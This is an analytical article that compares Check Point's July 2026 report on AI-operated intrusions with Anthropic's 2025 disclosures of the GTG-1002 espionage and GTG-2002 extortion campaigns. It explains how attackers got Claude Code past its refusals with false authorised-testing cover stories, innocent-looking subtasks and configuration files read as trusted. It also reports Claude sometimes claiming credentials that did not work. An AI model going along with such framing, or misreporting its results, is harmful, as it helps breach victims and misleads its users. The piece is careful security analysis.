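# Check Point's July 2026 report that AI now operates cyberattacks, compared with earlier reports of AI-run intrusions

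## What it means for AI to run an intrusion

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer network and what the attacker does once inside. For decades people did the hands-on work, using software to speed up the repetitive parts. Since 2025 AI companies and security firms have published accounts of intrusions in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, did much of that work itself. On 14 July 2026 the security firm Check Point concluded from such cases that AI has "crossed from assistant to operator" (Check Point Research, *AI Security Report 2026*).

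An operator is whoever carries out the hands-on work of an intrusion. Check Point applies the word to AI, while Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses it only for the human attackers, even when they typed very little. Two reports can therefore describe the same facts and seem to disagree, depending on what their writers count as hands-on work and which records they had.

### The stages of an intrusion

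MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It sorts them under fifteen goals, some of which (hiding from the defenders, for instance) run through a whole attack. Seven stages are enough to follow most cases. Before AI agents, a person's part in each was roughly this:

1. **Choosing a target.** A person picked an organisation for its secrets or its money, or took whichever one had left a weakness exposed.
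2. **Mapping it.** A person ran scanning software and read through the results to learn which machines and programs the organisation had.
3. **Getting in.** A person tried a stolen password, sent a deceptive email or exploited a software flaw.
4. **Collecting passwords.** A person searched the first machines for stored passwords and keys and tested what they opened.
5. **Moving between machines.** A person logged in to one system after another, looking for the valuable ones.
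6. **Taking data.** A person looked through files and databases, judged what was worth having and copied it out.
7. **Using or selling it.** A person read the material for intelligence, demanded a ransom or found a buyer.

Skilled people are slow at much of this. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says human operators spend hours or days on the steps. Some steps go faster. The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first machine they entered, and 27 seconds in the quickest case.

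One person usually didn't do all seven, either. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock up or steal data and demand payment. Keijzer's *Inside the world of ransomware part 2/3* distinguished seven human roles in these attacks, based on cases the security firm Northwave had handled. A broker gets into networks and sells the access. An affiliate buys it, takes control of the network and sets off the ransomware, while a data manager looks after the stolen files. Other people write the ransomware, negotiate, harass the victim's staff by phone and launder the money. Some negotiators did not know which company they were negotiating with.

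*Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, describes most break-ins as opportunistic, with criminals gaining access to many networks and then choosing the victims likely to pay. The human work that AI might replace was already divided among specialists. An AI system that handles everything from mapping to copying does the work of the broker, the affiliate and the data manager, but not that of the negotiator or the launderer.

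### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot takes in text and produces text. Someone who asks it how to repair a program has to run the suggested commands, read the results and return with the next question. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, read the results and choose its next step.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appears in most of the published intrusion cases, but its ordinary use is harmless. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a programmer who types only one sentence, asking it to fix some failing tests (small checks that a program behaves as it should). The agent runs the tests to see which ones fail, reads the error message, and searches for the file that the error points to. It then reads the file, edits it and runs the tests again. If a test still fails, the agent uses the new error message to make another attempt.

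This loop of command, result and next command distinguishes an agent from the scripts that attackers have used for decades. A script follows steps written in advance, and usually stops or continues incorrectly when it meets something its author did not foresee. An agent chooses each step based on the last result, which is useful in an unfamiliar network, where nobody can write out every step beforehand. But this also means that one misread result can make the later steps wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, listed irrelevant commands, losing track of the state of the operation and failure to recover from simple errors among the reasons why autonomous attacks remained limited. It also stated that nobody had reported an end-to-end attack by a general-purpose AI system in the real world. That changed in July, when the AI company Hugging Face disclosed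 a breach that AI agents had carried out from beginning to end, as *BlueSTAR* (2026) recounts. The agents were models under evaluation.

How often a person steps in depends partly on the agent's settings. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it edits a file or runs a command. In automatic mode, a second piece of software reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, and the user may not be asked at all. Autonomy is therefore different from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, defines capability as how well an agent performs on tests and autonomy as how far it acts without its user's involvement.

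One agent can also direct several others, which is called orchestration. The first agent splits a job into parts and starts a subagent for each. Every subagent keeps its own memory of the task and returns a summary when finished. A programmer might have one subagent read documentation while another looks for a bug. In the espionage campaign of GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a Chinese state-sponsored group, Claude divided attacks this way into scanning, password testing and data extraction, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Orchestration multiplies the commands that follow from a single human instruction, which matters for any estimate of the percentage of the work done by AI.

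### Three ways to count the human share

The human share is the part of an intrusion that people did. An investigator can measure it as people's share of the commands entered, the hours worked, or the decisions that set the attack's course.

An invented case shows how far apart the results can be. A thief wants customer records and chooses a freight company as her target. She rents a server and types 50 commands to set up an agent on it. The agent maps the company's systems and reports three possible ways in, and she picks one. Once inside, the agent finds an administrator's password and asks whether to use it, and she says yes. It then finds four databases, and she tells it to copy the one with the customer records. Finally, she decides to sell the records rather than demand a ransom. The agent has run 950 commands over nine hours, and she has spent three hours in total, mostly reading.

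| What the investigator counts | Thief | Agent | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Hours of work | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Decisions (company, way in, password, database, sale) | 5 | 0 | 100% |

A headline that AI carried out 95% of the attack would be accurate. So would one that a human being directed all of it.

Each count has a weakness. Commands are easy to count, but the total is easily inflated. An agent that checks a thousand addresses one by one runs a thousand commands, while a person would start one script. Each party's share of the time depends on how fast the model is. If a faster model did the agent's part in one hour instead of nine, the thief's share of the hours would rise from 25% to 75%, though she had done nothing more. Decisions come closest to what most people mean by being in charge, but the total depends on what counts as a decision. The agent also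 chose which machines to examine first and what to try when a password failed. An investigator who counted those choices would find hundreds of decisions, nearly all of them the agent's.

Researchers who classify AI incidents have faced the same difficulty and use rules to settle it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, uses four levels from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. At the first level, a person acts with the system as a tool. At the second, a person approves each of the system's acts before it takes effect. At the third, a person watches and could intervene, and at the fourth, nobody reviews the act or can stop it. The coder identifies the act that caused the harm and considers only who stood between that act and the people harmed. In the freight company's case, that act is the copying of the customer database, which the thief approved, so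 the 950 commands do not affect the level. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gives more weight to an agent's unsupervised commands. It codes an incident with the coding agent Replit as semi-autonomous because, although a user had delegated the task, the agent issued several consequential commands that nobody had individually approved.

Suppose the thief had instead told the agent to find any poorly defended company, take whatever would sell and offer it for sale. The commands might look much the same, but four or five of her decisions would have passed to the agent. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a legal analysis of civilians' cyber operations, proposes measuring how much the person had fixed when setting the system going and how much the system generated afterwards. The same software can fall anywhere on that scale. Goals that an agent sets for subagents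 count as the system's, because the person never specified them.

Published figures often mix the share of work AI does with the number of decisions humans make. For GTG-1002, *BlueSTAR* reports that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that humans were involved at only four to six decision points, but the number of decision points does not follow from the share of work. ATT&CK is little help here, because its categories describe what an attacker did, not who or what did it. When Anthropic sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity into ATT&CK's categories, all of them fit, but no category covered an agent that links the stages together or changes course by itself. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) list new AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques in the October release. A technique's label still needs a note saying who or what chose to use it.

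### What the evidence can show

Outsiders learn who did what in an intrusion from three kinds of record, which sit with three different parties.

Provider logs are an AI company's own records of a customer's requests, the model's output and the timing of both, so they are useful for counting commands and approvals. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic took sustained rates of several operations per second as proof that no person was steering each step. But Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. A provider's logs do not include work that an attacker does by hand or with another company's model. An analyst who had only the provider's logs would miss the freight thief's 50 commands, count 950 commands out of 950 as the AI's, and call the attack fully automated. A model's reports of its own success also need checking, since Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords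 that did not work. The company also decides how much of the logs others may see.

Recovered attacker files are the logs, scripts and data that researchers find on servers the attacker used. They can be surprisingly complete because Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result as plain text on the user's own computer, so that the user can resume the work later. If an attacker leaves that computer exposed to the internet, researchers can read the transcript and separate what a person typed from the commands the agent ran. They may also find hand-written tools and notes that no AI provider would have seen. The saved result of a command is better evidence than the agent's summary of it. Researchers cannot tell how much is missing, because the attacker may have deleted or altered files, or done much of the work on another machine that nobody found.

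The victim's records (logins, network traffic, access to files) are the best evidence that the intrusion happened, and of which machines the attacker reached and how much data left. They are poor evidence that AI was involved. A command looks the same on arrival whether a person typed it or a model produced it, and speed is only a hint, because ordinary scripts are fast too. Investigators can sometimes infer what happened from the pattern of activity. Keijzer and colleagues at Northwave, for example, noticed gaps of days or weeks between a break-in and the next activity, and inferred that a broker had been looking for a buyer. Such inferences need good logs, but many victims learn of an attack only at its very end, as the NCSC and NCA point out, and by then the older entries may be gone. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by the AI security company Irregular, argues that an agent-run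 campaign becomes visible only in how behaviour lines up across time, systems and organisations.

Most readers of a report hold none of these records. At least some of them can check the report using a list of indicators of compromise, the technical traces by which others can recognise the same attacker. Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, give as examples the internet addresses and domain names that an attacker used and the hashes of malicious files. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. A company that receives such a list can search its old logs for matches and may discover a break-in it had missed. The list can be short. For APT33, a group that the security industry considers state-sponsored, British officials and industry partners shared nine hashes and email subject lines, five addresses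 and seven domain names.

If a report contains indicators, other firms and victims can test its account against records the publisher never controlled. Without them, outsiders have to rely largely on the publisher's word. Indicators do go stale. Even a trivial edit to a file changes its hash, and an agent that writes a new script for each victim produces a new hash each time. GTG-1002 mostly used widely available tools, whose fingerprints don't identify a specific attacker. A match also confirms only part of an account. Finding the thief's server address in the freight company's logs would confirm her visit, but would not show whether she had typed fifty commands or a thousand.

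## What Check Point reported in July 2026

The July report is the second in a yearly series on AI and security, and is split evenly between attackers and the risks companies run by using AI themselves. In the introduction, titled "When AI Stopped Assisting and Started Operating", Lotem Finkelstein, vice president of the company's research arm, wrote that a year earlier Check Point had seen AI as a way to make existing attack techniques faster, cheaper and more accessible. Now, Finkelstein wrote, the company had evidence of intrusions in which AI "ran exploitation workflows autonomously", issuing thousands of commands with minimal human direction. An exploitation workflow is a chain of steps that turns a weakness into access.

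The claim is about hands-on work. In its summary of GTG-1002, Check Point Research credited AI with mapping the targets, exploiting flaws, collecting passwords, moving between machines and sorting data. Those are five of the seven stages of an intrusion, all except choosing the target and using what was stolen. Check Point called the techniques mostly familiar but said the change was that AI did in minutes what used to take a skilled attacker hours or days, and for much less money.

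### From "force multiplier" to "operator"

Check Point Research presented its first report on AI security, the *AI Security Report 2025* (2025), on 30 April 2025. Its researchers had searched the dark web, drawn on data from the company's product GenAI Protect and reviewed their own use of AI. The chapter on threats covered malware, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), the theft of AI accounts and the search for software flaws. According to the report, criminals quickly test each new language model after its release. The report's contents list has no heading for AI at work inside a victim's network.

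Looking back in 2026, Check Point summed up that position as "force multiplier", meaning that AI makes each attacker more effective without changing who carries out the attack. Check Point Research's *Cyber Security Report 2026*, a general survey published on 28 January 2026, still used the phrase in a heading, two months after Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign.

The first shift came on 29 March, when Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) listed "early signs" that attackers were using AI as a working part of live operations. The main example was RAPTOR, an open-source toolkit that established security researchers had built for legitimate use. It turns Claude Code into an agent that finds software flaws and writes code to exploit them. Check Point had seen criminals discussing RAPTOR on forums and thought it likely that some were testing similar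 set-ups in private, but it had no example of an actual intrusion.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), published on 26 May, has a section headed "AI as Live Attack Operator" that describes a move from experiments by states to everyday use by criminals. The digest includes two cases from outside investigations that had appeared in April. Gambit Security, a security firm, had reconstructed the breach of nine Mexican government agencies, and The DFIR Report, which publishes analyses of intrusions, had examined Bissa Scanner, a system for breaking into web servers in bulk. Check Point credited both cases to unnamed "researchers" and did not present them as its own work.

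In May, Check Point was still using inconsistent terms for AI's role. Under the heading about AI as an operator, it called Claude Code the attacker's "interactive exploitation assistant" and used "single operator" for the person who broke into the Mexican agencies. The digest's conclusion used a third term, "attack component". By 14 July, fifteen weeks after the "early signs", the headline claim was unequivocal. Check Point Research wrote on its website that where AI once helped attackers prepare, "it now runs the operation".

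### The cases behind the claim

The July report has a section with almost the same heading as the May digest, "AI as a live attack operator". It covers five cases in fewer than 200 words, and a box on the next page describes the Mexican breach more fully. Other organisations or writers had already published all five.

| Case | Original publisher | AI's part, in Check Point's summary |
|---|---|---|
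| GTG-1002, espionage against about 30 organisations | Anthropic | Claude Code did 80 to 90% of the tactical work |
| Breach of nine Mexican government agencies | Gambit Security | Claude Code broke in and explored the networks; GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, analysed the stolen data |
| Bissa Scanner | The DFIR Report | Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, helped the attacker to improve the system and pick out valuable access |
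| Theft of a database in under an hour | Sysdig, a security firm | An agent worked on its own after the break-in |
| Attacks on FortiGate devices worldwide | Cyber and Ramen, a security blog | DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and Claude helped at several stages |

Anthropic is the only one of these publishers named in the text. The other four appear as web links, so a reader who does not follow the links sees only "researchers" or "a documented incident".

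Some of the cases fit the heading better than others. Check Point placed AI "one step back from exploitation" in the Bissa operation, which makes it a poor example of AI as an operator. For GTG-1002, it wrote that Claude Code "reportedly" did most of the work, and noted that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise, which limited independent checks. In May it had gone further, writing that independent researchers disputed the disclosure for that reason. Check Point gives the database theft and the FortiGate attacks only one sentence each, too little to tell what people did in them.

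The Mexican breach is therefore Check Point's main evidence that AI now operates cyberattacks. It is also the only case for which Check Point counted anything besides targets: 1,088 typed instructions, 5,317 commands that the AI ran, and 34 sessions.

Finkelstein wrote in the introduction that Check Point had "documented intrusions" in which AI generated "thousands of commands across dozens of sessions". He seems to mean only the Mexican breach, because no other case in the chapter comes with figures like these. Gambit Security, not Check Point, documented that breach, from servers the attacker had used. Finkelstein also wrote that Check Point had "watched criminal groups breach government agencies at scale". The chapter describes only one such case, again the Mexican breach. One person carried it out, and researchers reconstructed it afterwards.

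For these five cases, Check Point is a secondary source, and its July report describes no AI-run intrusion beyond those in the five original accounts. The report can still be said to document the cases in the sense of collecting and describing what others have found, as annual surveys often do, and its attack chapter opens by citing "public reporting and real incidents". But the introduction also promises chapters grounded in Check Point's own incidents, telemetry and original case studies. A reader who takes that promise at face value will count Check Point as another first-hand source on AI-run intrusions, alongside Anthropic and Gambit Security.

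### What Check Point found for itself

Check Point did original research on how attackers build their software, which models they prefer and what happens on its customers' systems.

The best-known finding is VoidLink, a command-and-control framework that Check Point disclosed in January 2026. Attackers use this kind of software to direct machines they have broken into. VoidLink runs on Linux, the operating system of most servers, hides deep in the system and has more than 30 add-ons. Because of the code's quality, Check Point's researchers first suspected that a team had worked on it for months. Then they found planning documents that the developer had exposed by mistake.

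The documents pointed to one person using TRAE SOLO, the paid version of an AI programming tool from the Chinese company ByteDance. According to the March digest, the developer set out the goals and limits and had an AI agent draw up a plan for three imaginary teams, with schedules, coding standards and tests that each part had to pass. The agent then wrote the software in stages, each ending in code that worked, while the developer reviewed the results and gave directions. The plan covered about 30 weeks of work, but a first working version, with more than 88,000 lines of code, existed after about one week, around 4 December 2025. The recovered code followed the specifications so closely that Check Point Research had little doubt that it was produced this way.

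This is good evidence that AI can do most of the programming on a professional attack tool. But the AI's part ended when the code was finished. A person or an AI would still have to choose a victim, install VoidLink on the victim's machines and send it commands, and how VoidLink was written doesn't show which would do this. Neither the March digest nor the July report names anyone attacked with it.

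Check Point distinguished two kinds of AI-assisted malware. In the more common kind, a model helps to write a program that itself contains no AI. VoidLink is of this kind, as are two other programs that Check Point analysed: the encryption tool of the ransomware group FunkSec, which AI had probably helped to build, and a backdoor that a North Korean group used AI to write. The rarer kind calls a model while running on the victim's computer. LAMEHUG, for example, which Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025 and which Check Point described as linked to Russia, used the Chinese model Qwen to generate code. PromptLock, known as the first AI-powered ransomware, also called a model while it ran. These two programs come closer to AI acting inside an intrusion, but Check Point Research judged both to be nearer to proofs of concept than to widely used tools.

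The report's second source was the internal chat of The Gentlemen, a group that rents out ransomware to other criminals and had more than 330 published victims by May 2026. Members compared AI models, mainly to find the least restricted. The group's administrator had spent three days building Glocker, a program for managing their operations, with AI's help, but warned the others that "you still need to understand what you are doing". Members also talked about running a model on their own equipment to go through stolen data, but admitted they did not know how.

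Chats like these are valuable because criminals have less reason to impress one another than to impress buyers. They also bear on Check Point's claim on its website that hands-on use of AI in live intrusions had spread from states to "ordinary cyber criminals". The Gentlemen are Check Point's example of an ordinary, mid-tier group. In its account of their chats, members use AI to write tools and get advice, but nobody describes a model running commands in a victim's network. The group had only talked about running a local model on stolen data.

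Check Point also investigated an investment fraud in which AI seems to have dealt with victims directly. The fraudsters lured people into chat groups of about 90 members, almost all of them AI-generated characters who posed as experts and fellow investors. The timing and wording of the messages revealed that they were machine-generated. The fraud was not an intrusion, because the fraudsters relied on the victims' trust rather than breaking into anything.

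The third source was telemetry, the data that security products send back to their maker. *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* (Lee, 2026), an article in The Straits Times, described the report as based on threat intelligence from more than 100,000 customer organisations, with some 200 million attacks blocked each day. That is a huge sample, but the telemetry figures printed in the report measure what employees type into AI tools and how often someone sends malicious text to a customer's AI system, not how many attacks an AI carried out.

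Such a count would also be hard to get from blocked attacks, because commands run by AI closely resemble those of a skilled person, as Check Point Research noted in May. Check Point's first-hand look at live attacks by AI agents came four months after the July report. *Inside ARTEX* (2026) draws on the consoles of criminals who used an AI-powered testing platform.

### The release, the report and the headlines

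Check Point made the claim more strongly in some passages than in others. Its press release of 13 July stated that AI "now runs live intrusions with minimal human direction" (Check Point, 2026), while the opening of the report's attack chapter lists "live intrusion support" among AI's uses. Further down, the release narrows its claim to minimal human direction "between steps". That version would cover a person who types an instruction, waits while the agent runs five commands and then types the next one. In the Mexican breach, the average was about five commands per instruction, with 32 instructions in a typical session. The release gives the number of commands but omits the number of instructions, 1,088, which is the one figure that would let a reader judge how much direction there was.

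The release also states other details more strongly than the report does. In his introduction to the report, Finkelstein described the barrier of expertise between capable attackers and the rest as "compressing steadily", but the release quotes him as calling it "disappearing". The release also says officials have mandated deadlines as short as 12 hours for fixing the most critical flaws. According to the report, the 12 hours were advice from India's cyber security authority, while the binding American order allowed three days.

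However, Check Point also wrote in the report that AI makes a skilled attacker faster but "doesn't replace the judgment a human still needs to use the tool effectively". The passage is about scripts and utilities that attackers build with AI and does not directly address live intrusions, so it would be unfair to quote the sentence as a retraction of the main claim. Still, it is consistent with the Gentlemen administrator's warning and with how VoidLink's developer worked, and it shows that Check Point did not regard human skill as obsolete. The release contains no similar statement.

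The release is ambiguous about which AI tool generated the commands in the Mexican attack. It says the attacker used Claude Code to break in and "GPT-4.1, generating 5,317 AI-executed commands across 34 attack sessions", to analyse stolen data. This reads as if GPT-4.1 generated the commands, but the May digest makes clear that they came from Claude Code, which did the interactive work in the networks. GPT-4.1 processed the harvested data, and the attacker used its output to set tasks for new Claude sessions. Anyone checking the figure against provider logs would therefore need Anthropic's, not OpenAI's. The same sentence in the release attributes the figures to "industry reports", its only hint that they came from outside Check Point.

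Journalists took up the claim at different strengths:

- Lee wrote that AI had "automated significant parts" of intrusions, the most careful wording of the four, under a headline about attacks with little human input. The article also credits Claude Code, not GPT-4.1, with generating and running commands in the Mexican breach.
- Davison (2026), in *AI crosses from assistant to operator in cyberattacks*, repeated the release's phrase about live intrusions and minimal human direction.
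- Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it’s doing the break-in* attributes the documented intrusions to "researchers", without naming Anthropic or Gambit Security as the source.
- Mousicos (2026), in *AI Is Running Cyber Attacks, Says Report*, went furthest, with AI "running entire operations".

The Help Net Security headline also puts AI at the wrong stage. Check Point, citing Anthropic's analysis of misuse, wrote that attackers were using AI less for getting in and more for the work that follows. The phrase "entire operations" goes beyond any of the five summaries. Even in GTG-1002, the most automated campaign by Check Point's figures, people did 10 to 20% of the tactical work, in addition to choosing the targets.

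### Which models attackers use, and how the cases came to light

Check Point reported that attackers can misuse a mainstream commercial model, run a freely available model on their own equipment, or pay for a service made for criminals. It found the first option by far the most practical. Some attackers open accounts and others steal them. Bissa Scanner, for example, collected login details for AI services from more than 30,000 files that developers had left exposed. Criminal services had lost their reputation for quality, and a breach of the best known, WormGPT, exposed the payment details of over 19,000 customers.

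The evidence on self-run models comes largely from forums. Participants estimated a cost of $5,000 to $50,000 and three to twelve months of training, and they complained of invented answers. One seller of attack tools concluded that a local model was "more of a burden than something productive". RAPTOR's developers had seen similar results in their own tests, where commercial models reliably wrote usable code and local ones often failed.

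The finding is plausible for the criminals Check Point could observe, but weaker as a claim about all attackers. In March, Check Point Research noted that more capable attackers leave far fewer traces on open forums. A model run on private equipment also produces no provider logs, so its successful use is harder to discover than misuse of Claude or ChatGPT. The categories also overlap. Check Point listed Qwen and Kimi among the models that people can run themselves, then counted the same names as commercial tools when The Gentlemen recommended them.

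Check Point also reported a change in how attackers got round commercial models' safety rules. Cleverly worded requests worked less and less, because AI companies kept closing the gaps and banning accounts. Attackers increasingly put their instructions in configuration files, which a coding agent loads as trusted at the start of every session. This leaves less work for the human, since an attacker who has set up the file once doesn't need to work around the rules each time.

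In most of the cases, Finkelstein wrote, the attacker's own mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring revealed AI's role, rather than anything the victim had in place. The May digest makes the same claim about all of the cases. The July report's box on the Mexican breach attributes the discovery of AI's role to the attacker's mistake, "as with the other cases in this chapter". That cannot be right for GTG-1002, which only Anthropic's monitoring had detected, according to the May digest.

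Every version of the claim limits what the known cases can represent, because they are the ones in which someone slipped up or used a provider that was watching. In May, Check Point Research concluded that operations go unclassified if they avoid such slips or use stolen accounts or self-run models. There may therefore be many more AI-run intrusions than have been published, and the published cases can't show how common such intrusions are or how much human help they typically involve.

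### Companies' own use of AI, and what Check Point sells

The other half of the report relies much more on Check Point's own data. The share of employees' prompts that put sensitive information at high risk rose from 2% in October 2025 to 4% in May 2026, an eight-month period that Check Point elsewhere rounds up to a year. Each month, between 87% and 93% of organisations had at least one such prompt, and the average organisation used ten AI applications. Business services had the highest rate of any industry from January to May, at 5.91%, and Europe the highest of any region, at 3.95%. Check Point also recorded a fivefold rise between March and May in long prompt injections, texts containing hidden instructions for AI systems that read them. These figures describe leaks from companies and attacks on their AI tools, so they do not show whether AI operates intrusions.

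Check Point sells defences against nearly every threat the report describes. A chapter near the end names its products, including tools that monitor employees' prompts and ThreatCloud AI, its engine for blocking attacks. Check Point argued that because attackers run AI as an operator, defenders need a product that works at the same speed without waiting for a human. The final chapter, addressed to heads of security, recommends the report's insights together with "the suggested Check Point products".

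This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with what Check Point added, especially its inference from a handful of cases to a general shift in who runs attacks. It does not count against the five intrusions themselves, which others had described before Check Point did. The remedy also does not follow automatically from the cases. The victims' defences failed to reveal that an AI was involved, but a defender can block a stolen password or repair a known flaw without knowing that.

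## Anthropic's two disclosures of 2025

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002's espionage campaign, the most automated of the cases Check Point used. Eleven weeks earlier, it had reported on a criminal who used the same tool, Claude Code, for extortion. Both accounts rest on Anthropic's own logs. Anthropic presented the espionage campaign as much more autonomous than the extortion. People intervened less often in the espionage campaign, but the extortionist let the AI make some decisions that the spies made themselves.

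### The extortion case

The first case in Anthropic's August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) concerns a criminal the company labelled GTG-2002. This person may have attacked at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The Hacker News (2025) dated the thefts to July, while Anthropic later wrote that it had identified the case in June. The criminal threatened to publish stolen data instead of locking the victims' files, as ransomware does. Most demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid.

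Claude Code was involved in every stage. It scanned thousands of VPN gateways, which let staff connect to their employer's network from outside, and sorted the weak ones by country and technology. Inside a network, it looked for the most important machines and collected passwords. When security software blocked one of the attack tools, Claude rewrote the tool. It then went through the stolen records, which included social security numbers, bank details, patient files and export-controlled documents.

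Claude also read victims' financial records to judge how much ransom to demand, and wrote ransom notes that cited their finances, staff numbers and the regulations that applied to them, and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. For each victim it drew up a "profit plan" that compared blackmailing the organisation, selling the data to other criminals and blackmailing the people named in it. In a ransomware gang, the data manager and the negotiator would do much of this work.

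The criminal kept standing instructions in a file that Claude Code read in every session. The file contained preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic described it as only a guide to preferences and wrote that Claude still made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as how to enter a network, which data to take and how to word the demands. Anthropic also called AI "both a technical consultant and active operator", although it usually kept the word "operator" for people. Almost nine months later, Check Point used the same word in a heading of its May 2026 digest.

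In November, Anthropic described the extortion differently, writing that the criminal had started from VPNs that were already compromised and that humans had remained "very much in the loop", directing the operation. Parts of the August account support this. It said Claude had given direct support and real-time guidance during the break-ins, which implies that a person was talking to it. A sample session summary lists specific requests from the criminal, including requests to repair attack tools, locate financial systems and obtain citizens' records. Anthropic labelled these samples "simulated", so they illustrate how the criminal worked but are not evidence in themselves.

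Both descriptions can be true, because a person can direct an operation closely and still let the AI make important decisions. In November, Anthropic said people stepped in much less often in the espionage campaign than in the extortion, "despite the larger scale of the attack". But the espionage campaign was larger only in the number of organisations targeted. GTG-1002 tried to enter about 30 and succeeded at a few, while the extortionist may have affected 17 or more. Anthropic gave no percentage for the AI's share of the work in the extortion, so nobody can compare the two cases by that measure.

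Anthropic banned the extortionist's accounts, began building a classifier (software that flags suspicious requests) for this kind of activity, and shared technical indicators with partners.

### About 30 targets and as many as four break-ins

GTG-1002 targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) put the number at up to four, which would be a success rate of about 13%. The attackers stole sensitive information in some of the intrusions. Anthropic told the newspaper that the attackers had not broken into any part of the US government, but would not say whether they had tried. Anthropic did not name any of the targets.

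Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025. Logan Graham, who runs the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told Congress that December that one of Anthropic's automated systems for spotting misuse had raised an alert and staff had begun to investigate at once. The alert came within two weeks of the first attack activity that Anthropic could confirm, according to his testimony, which is printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

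Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out how far the campaign reached, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. The attackers therefore had up to two weeks before anyone noticed, and may have kept some accounts for part of those ten days. Anthropic also found signs that the attackers had passed their access to victims' networks to other teams for longer-term spying, and banning Claude accounts would not remove any such teams.

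### How the attackers divided the work

Before any attack, the group built a program, which Anthropic called a framework, that connected Claude Code to hacking tools and tracked each operation. The connections used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking language models to other software. Claude could use these connections to run commands on remote machines, operate a web browser, analyse code, test for weaknesses and confirm that an attack had worked. Most of the tools were free programs that professional security testers also use.

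A human operator started an attack by entering a target. The framework then had Claude map it, often along with several other targets. Claude acted as the orchestrator and handed small technical tasks to subagents. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by posing as employees of security firms doing authorised tests and by keeping each task small enough to look innocent. Graham testified that they ran many accounts at once, with separate copies of Claude working on different parts of the attacks, and hid behind a network they controlled.

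Anthropic divided the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing a target | Almost nothing | Entered the target and persuaded Claude to take part |
| 2. Mapping | Catalogued systems and possible weaknesses at several targets at once | Gave the initial direction |
| 3. Finding a way in | Found flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested it | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in |
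| 4. Passwords and movement | Collected passwords, worked out what each one opened and moved between systems | Reviewed the passwords and authorised their use, above all on sensitive systems |
| 5. Taking data | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take and keep |
| 6. Documentation | Kept records of the whole attack | Used the records to resume work or hand it to colleagues |

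People thus made at least four decisions in a complete attack: the target, the break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data. That matches the low end of Anthropic's estimate of "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign.

In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that Claude would list what it had found at a target, then wait for a person to review the list before continuing. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that the attackers launched their attacks "literally with the click of a button", and that their later messages were as short as "Yes, continue". But in some messages they questioned Claude's results, so they were correcting its work as well as approving it.

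The framework makes it harder to divide the work between people and AI. According to Anthropic, the orchestration logic stored the state of each attack, managed the move from one phase to the next and combined the results of many sessions. At least part of that logic was ordinary software that the attackers had written. When it started a new phase without human approval, it may have been following a rule that a person had set weeks earlier. People, their software and Claude therefore each did part of the work, but Anthropic's percentages cover only people and AI.

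Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was "the hardest part of this entire system" and that people had done it.

### What the 80 to 90% counts

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic published no breakdown of that figure, but its report gives times for two examples, which allow a rough check.

In the first example, a break-in, Claude scanned the target, found a flaw, wrote and tested code to exploit it, and reported back. After a person reviewed the report and approved the attack, Claude broke in and explored the internal systems. Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

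In the second example, Claude stole data from a database. It logged in with a stolen password, extracted account details, identified the most powerful accounts and created a hidden account for later use. It then downloaded the results, sorted them and wrote a summary. A person reviewed the summary and approved the final selection. Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes.

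The human share of the time in the break-in was between about 1% and 14%. It was 2 minutes out of 242 if the shortest review went with the longest run, and 10 minutes out of 70 if the longest review went with the shortest run. The range for the database theft is almost the same, from 5 minutes out of 365 to 20 out of 140.

Those extremes are unlikely, because a longer run usually leaves more to review. If short runs had short reviews and long runs had long ones, humans accounted for 3 to 4% of the time in the break-in and 4 to 5% in the database theft. Claude accounted for the other 95% or more, which is higher than Anthropic's figure.

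Counting steps gives a closer measure of how the work was divided between Claude and the person. Anthropic listed 14 actions by Claude and two by the person for the break-in, and nine by Claude and two by the person for the database theft.

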